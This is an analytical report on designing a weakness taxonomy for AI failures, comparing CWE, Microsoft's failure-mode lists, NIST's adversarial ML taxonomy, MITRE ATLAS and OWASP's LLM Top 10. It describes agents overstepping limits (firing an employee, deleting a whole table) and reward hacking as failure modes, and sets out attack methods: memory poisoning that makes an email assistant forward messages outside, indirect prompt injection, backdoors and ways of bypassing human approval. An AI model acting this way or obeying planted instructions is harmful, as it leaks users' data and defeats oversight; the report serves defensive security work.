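# Design requirements for a weakness taxonomy of AI failure modes

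## Faults, weaknesses, attacks and harms

A weakness taxonomy is an organised list of the conditions that let systems fail. Each entry has a name and a definition, so that people investigating different failures can tell whether they have found the same cause. Software security has had such a list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), since 2006. AI developers, testers and regulators have many lists too, but most of them classify attacks, intentions, priorities or harms. Anyone who wants a weakness taxonomy for AI first has to distinguish between faults, weaknesses, attacks and harms.

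A shop's support chatbot uses a language model and can call a tool that refunds money to a customer's card. The shop allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase, but the tool pays any refund the chatbot submits without checking the purchase date. A customer with a five-month-old order falsely claims that a manager has already approved an exception. The chatbot calls the tool, and the shop loses $400.

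The weakness is the missing date check, a condition in the system's design that can contribute to failures. Other companies' booking or banking assistants may have the same kind of weakness. The vulnerability is that weakness in this shop's product, where a customer can exploit it. The attack is the false message. The failure is the refund, an event in which the system violated the shop's stated policy. The harm is the lost $400. The case becomes a recorded incident when somebody at the shop writes it up.

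Most of these can occur without the others. The check was missing for months before anyone lied to the chatbot. An honest customer who misremembers a date can cause the same failure without an attack, and if the card company rejects the payment, the failure does no financial harm. The weakness is present in all these cases, and engineers can remove it before anything goes wrong.

### Faults, errors and failures

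*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a closely related vocabulary from dependable computing, in which faults, errors and failures form a sequence. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the error reaches the service that users receive and makes it depart from what it should be.

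In the shop, the missing check is a fault, the approval of an ineligible refund in the system's records is an error, and the payout is the failure. An error does not always cause a failure. If a nightly audit cancels ineligible refunds before the shop pays them, the fault remains and the error has occurred, but there is no failure. Luck can also prevent a failure, such as when a later step happens to overwrite the bad data or nothing reads it.

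The sequence also repeats from one component to the next, because a component's failure is an external fault for whatever depends on it. The model's belief in the imaginary manager is a failure of the model and an external fault for the refund system. So the "cause" of the $400 loss depends partly on where an investigator draws the system's boundary. The definition allows for this with the words "adjudged or hypothesized."

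"Fault" is a broader term than "weakness". Avižienis and colleagues count an attack as a fault, specifically a malicious external one, and they also count a cosmic ray that hits a chip and an operator's wrong setting. They reserve "vulnerability" for an internal fault that enables an external one to do damage. A weakness taxonomy covers internal faults, and it describes kinds of fault rather than the particular instance an engineer looks for in a broken product.

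A fault can lie dormant because it produces an error only when a particular input arrives while the system is in a particular state. The missing date check causes no error as long as every customer who asks for a refund qualifies. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most faults that remain in large, complex software after development produce errors only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which makes them hard to reproduce.

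A 2026 bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, followed this pattern. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's account. On March 26, the company shipped a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so that users could resume faster. A bug repeated the clearing on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. In the 2004 vocabulary, the fault is the faulty clearing code, which was in the software around the model and not in the model itself. An hour's idleness activates the fault, the stripped session is the error, and the forgetful answers are the failure. Anthropic's tests and its employees' daily use both missed the bug. InfoQ (2026) attributes this partly to the bug appearing only in stale sessions and partly to employees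 running different builds from the public's.

An earlier episode at the same company shows that symptoms may reveal little about their causes. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers at overlapping times. One was a latent bug in a compiler, the program that turns a model's code into instructions for a chip, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Another sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by InfoQ (2025), each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and users' reports "didn't point to any single cause". Sorting those complaints by symptom would have revealed little about what to repair. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, has separate taxonomies for faults, symptoms and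 root causes, then looks for statistical associations among them.

People can also disagree about whether a failure happened at all. A system may follow its specification exactly and still do something its users find unacceptable, in which case the fault lies in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". Suppose the shop's policy said nothing about defective goods, and the chatbot refunded a broken kettle after 40 days. The software would not crash or show an error message, and only someone who knows what the shop intended could call the refund right or wrong. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* covers such problems under "business logic". It notes that telling them apart from legitimate behaviour takes knowledge of the business's rules, and that automatic code analysis may not find them. Much of what people ask of AI systems can likewise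 be judged only by someone who knows what was intended, so the definition of failure has to mention a stated specification or policy.

### What CVE and CWE record

Software security has two catalogues that began at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE developed in 1999, identifies single vulnerabilities in particular products. Each vulnerability gets a number so that vendors, researchers and customers know they mean the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, damaging confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under these rules, a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

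CWE, which grew out of CVE, records the kinds of weakness that cause vulnerabilities. For example, CWE-798 is the use of hard-coded credentials, such as a password that a programmer has written into the source code, where administrators cannot change it. MITRE's *New to CWE* explains that an entry also covers how the weakness gets into products, how to remove it and which CVE records are examples of it. Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The other entries include groupings and views that help people find the weaknesses. The weaknesses range from very general to very specific, and some concern AI products.

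Even specialists use "vulnerability" and "weakness" differently. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, quotes three definitions of "vulnerability" from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), all of which begin with the word "weakness". Alec Summers, who leads both projects at MITRE, says in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that one of the biggest difficulties for newcomers is telling a vulnerability from its underlying weakness. Some choose a label that describes the outcome rather than the condition that caused it.

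### What a weakness taxonomy is for

The most familiar use is counting. MITRE ranks the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses each year, and for the 2025 edition, as MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains, its team started from 39,080 CVE records. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) puts the number of distinct weaknesses in that dataset at 571, or about one for every 68 records. The team then gave each weakness a score:

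Score = Fr × Sv × 100

Fr is the number of records that carry the label, rescaled so that the rarest weakness gets 0 and the most common gets 1. Sv is the average severity of those records, rescaled in a similar way. The rarest weakness therefore scores zero however bad its consequences are. MITRE intends this because it holds that a list of priorities should leave out mistakes that developers are not making. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but it would suit AI poorly if the worst failures have hardly happened yet. The count also depends on how records are labelled, and automated scanning flagged 9,468 of them, 24% of the total, as candidates for relabelling.

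Counting weaknesses helps an organisation choose preventive work. The shop could teach its chatbot to distrust customers who mention managers, but that would block only one attack. Putting an eligibility check into every tool that moves money would close the same gap for vouchers, cancellations and requests no customer has tried yet. Summers argued in an interview with Help Net Security that when one underlying problem keeps producing vulnerabilities, treating each as a separate event costs more than fixing the problem, though the interview gives no figures. MITRE's *User Stories*, a set of sketches of how people use CWE, includes a similar case in which a company's security response team looks for weaknesses that recur in its own products and uses them to decide where the development process needs work.

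Testers can also use the shared list to state which weaknesses their tests cover. The number of tests doesn't show this, because ten thousand hostile messages to the shop's chatbot could all probe the same weakness. MITRE's 2007 draft *CWE Stakeholder Analysis* reports that companies that sell code scanners want to compare the number of weaknesses found with the number tested, and that their customers want to know which weaknesses a scanner misses.

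The last use matters most where nobody can list everything that might happen. A customer can type anything, so a risk assessor who tries to list scenarios for the chatbot will never finish. The assessor can instead go through a list of weaknesses and ask, for each tool, whether anything other than the model checks a request before money is transferred. This gives the assessment a structure and a place to stop, but doesn't make it complete, because an assessor who works from a list will miss what the list omits. Avižienis and colleagues similarly point out that protective measures rest on assumptions about which faults will occur, and fall short when the real faults differ.

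These uses call for different designs. For counting, each incident should go under one entry, and entries should be broad enough to collect more than one or two cases. A tester prefers narrow entries, with separate ones for a missing date check and a missing identity check, because each needs its own test. An engineer planning preventive work wants entries that match repairs some team can make. A risk assessor needs the taxonomy to include weaknesses that have never caused a reported incident, which a ranking by frequency would place at the bottom or omit.

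*A Comparison of the CWE Development and Research Views* (Christey, 2008) compares two ways of arranging largely the same weaknesses. The Research view is meant to be exclusive, meaning that entries do not overlap, and repeatable, meaning that people with equal expertise choose the same entry. Christey expected developers to find it unintuitive. The Development view uses many overlapping categories that developers already know, but two people may follow different paths through them and choose different labels. The Research view was not yet exclusive. Its entries had 1.2 parents on average, slightly more than the Development view's 1.1, although a strictly exclusive arrangement would give each entry at most one.

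Other people wanted different groupings. One MITRE list of proposed views includes groupings by severity, affected system resource, attack, and the development phase in which the problem arises. MITRE's *CWE Usage Scenarios* (2007) describes a user who wants the highest-priority entries "for some definition of 'priority'". CWE responded by keeping one set of entries and providing several views of it. This eases the disagreement over grouping but doesn't settle what an entry should describe or in how much detail.

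### The questions a designer must answer

Order matters here, since nobody can test whether people apply labels consistently before deciding what the labels name.

1. What do the existing AI lists sort, and could one of them already serve as a weakness taxonomy?
2. Which conditions count as weaknesses in an AI system, where much of the behaviour comes from training and no programmer wrote it down?
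3. How can entries describe causes without sliding into effects, especially when one weakness leads to another?
4. What happens when somebody applies the schemes to real AI incidents?
5. How general or specific should an entry be?
6. Do different people, given the same case, choose the same entry?
7. How can the list take in new kinds of failure without spoiling the labels that people have already assigned?

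## What Microsoft and NIST classify

Microsoft published a list of machine-learning failure modes in 2019 and a second list, for AI agents, in 2025. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, and MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Security teams can use any of these to plan tests and defences. Most entries are attacks, and the weaknesses that let those attacks succeed appear mainly in the descriptions and recommended defences.

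### Intentional and unintentional failures

Microsoft's first list, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), covers both attacks on machine learning and failures that involve no attacker, so that developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers could use the same words for them. Researchers had written more than 200 papers on such attacks in the previous two years. The paper defines an intentional failure as one caused by an active adversary trying to subvert the system. In an unintentional failure, the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The list has 11 intentional modes and six unintentional ones.

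Three of the intentional modes are attacks on a working model through its inputs. An attacker can alter an input slightly, for example by adding noise to a normal X-ray so that the model classifies it as abnormal. An attacker can also use physical objects, such as glasses that defeat face recognition, or reprogram a model, as researchers did when they made an image classifier count squares.

Four failure modes involve extracting confidential information. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion recovers private features of that data. Model stealing recreates the model itself, and researchers have used it to copy a credit-risk model in 10 minutes with 1,150 queries. In the fourth mode, a malicious supplier can use a model to recover a customer's training data.

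Three other modes corrupt a model before its owner uses it. In one poisoning experiment, researchers added malicious samples to a medical dataset at a rate of 8%, which changed the model's recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by 75% for half the patients. An attacker can also tamper with a model that other people download, or train a model with a backdoor so that it misbehaves when it sees a hidden trigger. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can make the model read it as a speed limit sign. In the last intentional mode, an attacker exploits ordinary bugs in the software around the model.

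The first unintentional mode is reward hacking, in which a system exploits a gap between the reward its designers specified and the result they wanted. Side effects are damage a system does while pursuing its goal, as when a robot knocks over a vase because its reward covers only moving a box. Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it learned in. For example, agents that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation failed to avoid it after researchers moved it slightly. Natural adversarial examples are unaltered inputs that the system still gets wrong. Common corruptions are everyday disturbances such as fog, noise or a tilted image. Incomplete testing means that nobody tested the system in the conditions it was meant for.

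These entries are different kinds of thing. Membership inference is an attack, reward hacking is a system behavior, and distributional shift is a condition of use. Incomplete testing is a fault in the development process, and an incompletely tested system may still work.

One case can therefore fit several entries. Suppose developers train and test a delivery robot's vision model only on images taken in sunshine, and the robot misses a kerb in fog. That is a distributional shift, a common corruption and a case of incomplete testing. The developers would fix the lack of foggy images in the training set, but that flaw has no entry of its own. The case also doesn't fit the definition of an unintentional failure well, because the definition describes a formally correct outcome and missing a kerb isn't one.

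The overlap does little harm to the list's declared purpose of giving people a common vocabulary and helping engineers look for threats. Siva Kumar and colleagues noticed that developers and lawyers tended to translate machine-learning failures into familiar attacks such as data theft. So they recorded whether the attacker violates the usual rules of access in each intentional mode, and in seven of the 11 the attacker does not. A lawyer can see from this that a law against unauthorised access may not cover poisoning a dataset. They also report that Microsoft changed its development process across the company. Engineers who build machine-learning systems got a threat model, a structured way to look for possible attacks before release, and incident responders got a standard process for classifying machine-learning vulnerabilities.

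The unintentional failure modes are less developed. One column of the list records whether each attack compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For all six unintentional modes, the entry in that column is "Safety of the system", so the column doesn't distinguish them.

### Sorting by intent before anyone knows it

Anyone who uses the 2019 list must first decide whether an adversary caused the failure. In the refund example, the same missing check lets through a customer who lies and one who misremembers a date. The lie counts as an intentional failure and the mistake as an unintentional one, but the shop may never learn which one occurred.

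Access logs often won't show whether an attacker caused a failure, because in the seven attacks that break no access rules, the attacker queries the system or supplies data much as any user would. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), reports two theoretical results that add to the difficulty. Without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural feature of the data. Detecting inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier is equivalent to building a classifier that such inputs can't fool, which is itself very hard.

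Both results concern what someone can tell from the data or the inputs. Investigators can also trace accounts and talk to people, and some attacks are obvious from their scale. Vassilev and colleagues mention attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. They also describe poison forensics, which traces a poisoning attack back to the malicious training samples, but only after someone has detected the attack. Investigators can often determine intent eventually, but someone classifying a failure from the first report may have to guess.

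A 1994 list of computer risks had a similar problem. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) objects to the list's term "misuse" because it implies deliberate agency and leaves out accidental oversights. A designer can avoid this problem by making intent a separate field that allows "unknown". The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published AI risks, also treats intent as one axis among several. If the shop later learns that its customer lied, it updates the intent field and keeps the weakness label. If intent were the first branch, the shop would have to move the case to the other half of the list.

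### Failure modes of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending emails or changing a database, to reach a goal. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find out how they fail, published a taxonomy of 27 failure modes for agents. According to Microsoft, the team first catalogued failures from its tests of the company's own agents. Other groups in the company then vetted the list, and interviews with outside practitioners helped refine it. The team also considered designs that nobody had built yet.

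Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, divide the modes in two ways:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | 4 modes, including organisational knowledge loss | 6 modes, including agent impersonation |
| **Existing** | 7 modes, including hallucinations | 10 modes, including memory poisoning |

In a security failure, the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure typically harms users or society, for instance when the system gives one group worse service than another. Novel failure modes occur only in agents, while existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

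Safety and security failures differ in what they damage, and "novel" depends on what people had already seen in 2025, so neither division concerns causes. Whether a failure is novel is also open to argument. The taxonomy lists organisational knowledge loss, in which a company delegates work to agents and forgets how to do it, as a novel mode. Yet Bryan and colleagues describe it as a subset of overreliance, which people had worried about with chatbots before agents were common.

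In memory poisoning, an attacker plants instructions in an agent's stored memory, and the agent later recalls and follows them. The red team tested this on an email assistant that decided for itself what to remember. An early email told it to forward future messages about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant obeyed in four of 10 cases, and in the other six it had not consulted its memory before answering. After the team changed the assistant's instructions to encourage it to check its memory, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

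The entry is named after the attack, but the case study also identifies two weaknesses that developers can repair. The assistant could store a memory without anyone's authorisation, and nothing checked whether a memory made sense before the assistant acted on it. The same weaknesses could cause trouble without an attacker, for example if a colleague sent a mistaken instruction that the assistant remembered for months.

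Other entries come closer to weaknesses. "Incorrect permissions", "insufficient isolation" and "excessive agency" describe how somebody set up the agent. Excessive agency covers an agent given too few limits and too little direction. In that entry's example, a manager asks a personnel agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent fires the employee.

Two of the safety modes have similar examples. Under "prioritization leading to user safety issues", an agent whose job is to add database entries runs short of space and deletes all the old ones. Under "misinterpretation of instructions", a user asks an agent to delete one record and it deletes the whole table. These two cases and the firing fall into three different cells of the table above, but in all three the agent could take a drastic action without anyone's approval. An approval step outside the model could have prevented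 the damage. A company that counted its incidents by weakness instead of failure mode would group the three cases as one problem and know to build that step.

Bryan and colleagues also give a separate list of eight effects, such as incorrect decisions and the loss of users' trust. Separating effects from modes is a good idea, but the list doesn't help much in telling the modes apart, because all six novel security modes have the same six effects. The list also includes knowledge loss, although organisational knowledge loss is already a mode.

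Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven modes based on 12 months of red-team tests against deployed agents. One covers visual attacks, such as text too small for a person to read, because agents that operate graphical interfaces had moved into production. Others reflect the spread of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. MCP software had 99 new CVE records in 2025.

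Some of the new modes overlap. Hiding instructions in a third-party tool's description may count as both "agentic supply chain compromise" and "MCP/plugin abuse". If the agent then quietly pursues the attacker's goal, the case also counts as "goal hijacking". Microsoft added goal hijacking because the first version had not distinguished clearly enough between how an attacker compromises an agent and what the attacker wants from it. The distinction is useful, but two separate fields would capture it better than another entry in the same list.

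The red team succeeded most consistently at bypassing human approval. Testers sent so many approval requests that users stopped reading them, exploited approval steps that the system triggered only some of the time, and broke harmful actions into steps that each looked harmless. The taxonomy groups these methods under one mode, "human-in-the-loop bypass", but the tests exposed at least three weaknesses: no limit on requests, an approval step that the system can skip, and a review that looks at each step in isolation. Microsoft's recommended defences are more specific than the entry: monitoring the frequency of requests, triggering approval deterministically and analysing behaviour across whole sessions. The designer of a weakness taxonomy could start from such defences and name the condition that each one corrects.

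Microsoft calls the revised taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It advises developers to ask of each mode whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. The modes suit this exercise because a tester can turn them into attack scenarios. When developers ask under what conditions a mode can occur, they are looking for weaknesses, most of which the taxonomy does not list.

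### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST AI 100-2 E2025, published in March 2025, has a narrower purpose. Vassilev and colleagues aim to standardise terms for attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and to describe defences against them. They leave ordinary computer attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. They also exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without an adversary.

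The taxonomy first separates predictive AI, which classifies things or estimates quantities, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It then sorts attacks along four more axes:

- **Learning stage.** The attack takes place during training or after deployment.
- **Goal.** The attacker wants to disrupt the system's availability, violate its integrity or compromise privacy. Generative AI has a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.
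- **Capability.** The attacker may control some training data, the model itself or the documents and web pages that a generative model reads, or may only be able to send queries. For predictive AI, the options also include control of the source code and of the data the deployed model receives, and there is a label limit for attackers who can't choose the labels on their training samples.
- **Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows everything about the system and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing. Gray-box attackers are in between.

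Vassilev and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on VirusTotal, a service that analyses malicious software. Someone submitted similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, and the service, which kept learning from new submissions, began to misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues also describe indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. In their example, an assistant built into an email program reads the planted text and forwards some of the user's emails to the attacker.

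| Axis | Poisoning of VirusTotal | Injection into an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive | Generative |
| Learning stage | Training, through continual updates | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Integrity: misclassify one ransomware family | Privacy: obtain the user's emails |
| Attacker's capability | Control of some training data, probably not of its labels | Control of a resource that the model reads |
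| Attacker's knowledge | Probably black-box | Black-box is enough |

The entries for knowledge are inferences from the attacks, since anyone can upload a file or send an email without knowing how the model works. The remark about labels is also an inference. Vassilev and colleagues note that such services often take their labels from antivirus signatures or another outside source, which the attacker doesn't control. The entry for the goal depends on what the attacker wanted. If the people who sent the ransomware samples meant to make the whole service unreliable, the attack would be an availability violation.

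When the attacker's goal and the learning stage are separate axes, two analysts who disagree about the goal can still agree that the attack took place during training. The learning stage also distinguishes attacks with similar names. Microsoft's memory poisoning, for example, happens after deployment and doesn't change the training data. Vassilev and colleagues classify a related attack, in which someone poisons the documents that a generative model consults, under indirect prompt injection.

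NIST numbers attacks less consistently. Prompt injection has one number, NISTAML.018, which appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain attacks. An organisation that recorded only these numbers would lose the attacker's goal in its prompt injection cases and split its model poisoning cases into three groups. A designer has to decide whether an attack keeps the same number in every category or gets a new one in each, and apply that rule throughout. If the goal has its own axis, the number doesn't need to repeat it.

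The 2025 edition replaced one that NIST published in January 2024 under the label E2023, which used the same five axes (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024). The new edition added the numbered index, sections on agent security and on benchmarks, and accounts of real-world attacks. It replaced "abuse violations" with misuse enablement. It also dropped a heading on deserialization vulnerabilities, which can let an attacker run malicious code when a program loads a saved file. That heading was one of the few that named a software flaw instead of an attack.

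As of November, NIST's web page for the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues listed no 2026 edition. The edition before 2025 was more explicit about the limits of its scope, and excluded unintentional factors such as design flaws and biased data even when an adversary might exploit them.

### One weakness, many attacks

MITRE ATLAS has a similar scope but describes attackers' behaviour in more practical detail. It lists tactics (an attacker's aims at each stage of an operation) and techniques (ways of achieving them). It grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations created in 2020. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques as of September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 additions and a change to monthly releases. EC-Council, a cybersecurity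 training organisation, gives later totals of 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. Each technique also has a maturity level, such as "feasible", which means that someone has shown it to work in a research or academic setting. A weakness taxonomy could use a similar field to include conditions that have not yet caused a reported incident.

ATLAS is useful to people who have to anticipate attackers. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for the techniques attackers depend on most, so that defenders can concentrate on detecting or blocking them. OpenClaw's developers also need to know which parts of their software to repair. Microsoft reports that an audit soon after the agent's launch found 512 vulnerabilities. A list of attacker techniques would not sort these by the mistakes that caused them.

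Neither ATLAS nor NIST's taxonomy covers failures without an attacker, such as the Claude Code bug that kept clearing the model's reasoning. The nearest entry in Microsoft's 2019 list is incomplete testing. That entry explains how the bug reached users, but someone looking for similar bugs would need to know that the code repeated an operation it should have performed once.

Attack lists also spread a single weakness across several entries. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. If an attacker plants an instruction in a web page or an email, the model may follow it. They say this shared channel underlies many security vulnerabilities in applications built on language models, and they compare it with the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs commands hidden in a user's input. CWE has an entry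 for prompt injection, but NIST's taxonomy has entries for the attacks that exploit the shared channel, such as direct and indirect prompt injection, and the channel itself appears only in the explanation.

One attack can also depend on several weaknesses. The email assistant that forwards private messages to an attacker can't reliably distinguish data from instructions and can write to any address without approval. Vassilev and colleagues found that no existing defence fully prevents indirect prompt injection, so they suggest designing systems assuming it will sometimes succeed. A developer could let the assistant send mail only to approved addresses. That would stop the forwarding in NIST's example and in Microsoft's memory poisoning test. It would also stop the assistant from accidentally sending a confidential file to a stranger with a similar name, a failure for which NIST has no entry.

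## What OWASP and the MIT AI Risk Repository classify

Two other well-known lists cover failures without an attacker, which NIST and ATLAS leave out. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten most critical security risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs). Its list includes a few real weaknesses alongside attacks and consequences. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from earlier frameworks. Its "causal" taxonomy records who caused a risk, when, and whether they meant to, but not the technical condition that made the failure possible.

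### Ten risks of four kinds

OWASP published the third edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August 2026 and presents it as a practical guide for developers, architects and security teams (OWASP, 2026). The descriptions in the table draw on Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and on Eric's (2026) *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, the Taiwanese site iThome's walk-through of the official document. This report adds the last column, which applies the distinctions from the refund example and uses "consequence" for both failures and harms.

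| Entry, in rank order | What it covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Attack |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Personal data, trade secrets or passwords leak | Consequence |
| 3. Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | Weakness |
| 4. Supply chain | Models, datasets or software from outside bring problems with them | Supply route |
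| 5. Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that shapes the model or its answers | Attack |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Nothing limits how much computing the application does | Weakness |
| 7. Misinformation | People or programs act on false but credible output | Consequence |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | A user extracts instructions or other material that the developer meant to hide | Consequence |
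| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | The store of documents that the application searches has flaws | Weakness |
| 10. Improper output handling | The application passes the model's output to other software unchecked | Weakness |

The entry for unbounded consumption groups cases by cause. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker can exploit an application without usage limits to disrupt the service, run up the owner's bill, or copy the model by querying it many times. These harms differ, but the same missing limits permit all of them. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can also exhaust a budget, even without an attacker. Cohen recommends budgets for each user, limits on tool calls, and timeouts, all of which an engineer can check for before release.

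The misinformation category groups cases by result. The causes include hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data, and they need different fixes. A clearer prompt won't correct biased data, for example, so a developer who learns that a product has a misinformation problem still has to find out what to repair.

Excessive agency is probably the most instructive entry for a designer of a weakness taxonomy. OWASP traces it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. A developer can address these root causes by removing a tool, narrowing a permission or adding an approval step, so each cause could be its own entry under excessive agency. Whether agency is excessive depends on what the job requires. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, argues in ReversingLabs's article that an AI system needs plenty of agency to find and close its own security gaps. Permission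 to rewrite production code would be excessive for a shop's chatbot but might be essential for Maccherone's self-repairing system. The entry therefore has to refer to a stated task, much as the definition of failure refers to a stated policy.

The ninth entry, which has "weaknesses" in its name, mainly groups problems by the component they involve, which is document search. Many applications search a store of documents for relevant passages and give them to the model, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. For the search, the application turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The entry covers searches that ignore a user's permissions, leaks between customers who share a store, attempts to reconstruct text from its embedding, and planted documents. It therefore includes both weaknesses, such as a missing permission check, and attacks,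 such as planting a document.

The supply chain category describes where a problem came from. If a company downloads a model with a planted backdoor, the case belongs under both supply chain and poisoning. Knowing where the model came from helps the company decide which supplier to question. The weakness might be that nobody checked the model's origin before installing it, and that weakness would exist even if the model were harmless.

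Two of the consequences also overlap. Eric points out that sensitive information disclosure concerns what leaks, and hidden context exposure concerns a common place it leaks from. A password in a chatbot's hidden instructions counts as both once a user extracts it. The condition to repair is the password's presence in the instructions, which closely resembles the hard-coded credentials of CWE-798. OWASP advises assuming that users will discover hidden context, keeping credentials out of it, and never relying on it alone to decide who may do what.

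The refund case fits at least three entries. The customer's false message is arguably a prompt injection, since it led the model to do something the shop did not intend. The chatbot's power to pay any refund is excessive agency. The refund tool also accepted the model's output without checking it, which is improper output handling. A developer can learn something useful from each entry, so OWASP does not need to make anyone choose between them, but an analyst counting causes has to pick one.

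In a diagram that Eric describes, OWASP sorts the entries by their role in an attack. The ways into a system are in the outer ring, and three impacts are in the centre. Between them are four "amplifiers", which can turn a small compromise into a serious one: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Three of the four are weaknesses in the table above, so OWASP comes close to separating attacks, weaknesses and consequences. However, unbounded consumption is presumably one of the impacts, and the amplifiers all have dashed outlines to show that they can play more than one role. For example, excessive agency can be the way in if the model calls a tool that an attacker controls.

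Eric also tried grouping the entries by where a developer would build the defence. For six of the ten entries, OWASP's recommended measures were mainly three: giving each component only the access it needs, checking permissions outside the model, and checking output before anything uses it. Eric alone made this count, after predicting it would be seven. The result suggests that a taxonomy organised around repairs would have fewer general entries than OWASP's list and more detail under each.

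The project leaders give similar advice for the whole list. They tell developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and instead to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity software company, explained to ReversingLabs that a model's responses are probabilistic, but a developer can set firm rules about what the model has permission to do. Maccherone replies that nobody can approve all of an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new each time the agent runs, and would put more effort into detecting failures and tracing their causes. For both approaches, developers need names for conditions outside the model, such as a missing permission check or a missing log.

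### How OWASP ranks the entries

Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026 OWASP combined a community vote with incident data:

Score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

OWASP's September announcement (2026) mentions "thousands" of incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's account of the document, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. ReversingLabs reports the same numbers and attributes them to Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair. The project took the records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers that read each record and assigned it to a category.

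According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could otherwise override practitioners' judgement. They consider the data's quarter share of the weighting enough to move an entry by one tier when the vote and the data differ widely.

How far the incidents can change the order depends on how OWASP puts them on the same scale as the votes. OWASP can't simply be averaging ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and would have come 11th or lower by incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agree on sensitive information disclosure, which would score about 2 and take first place ahead of prompt injection. Presumably OWASP uses something finer than ranks, such as shares of the vote, or limits how far the data can move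 an entry.

Many of the records also don't describe an actual failure or harm, since vulnerability databases include flaws that nobody has exploited yet. The mix of databases particularly affects the count for misinformation, because a false answer with no security impact doesn't qualify as a vulnerability under the CVE rules. Most of the misinformation cases therefore probably came from the harm database. Misinformation would have ranked higher if OWASP had taken more of its records from that database, and it might have almost disappeared from the count if OWASP had used only vulnerability databases.

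MITRE's Top 25 takes severity into account as well as frequency, but Invicti and ReversingLabs mention no severity score when they describe OWASP's method. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by another security company, concludes from the incidents that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. A count of cases can show that such failures are common, but not how much they cost.

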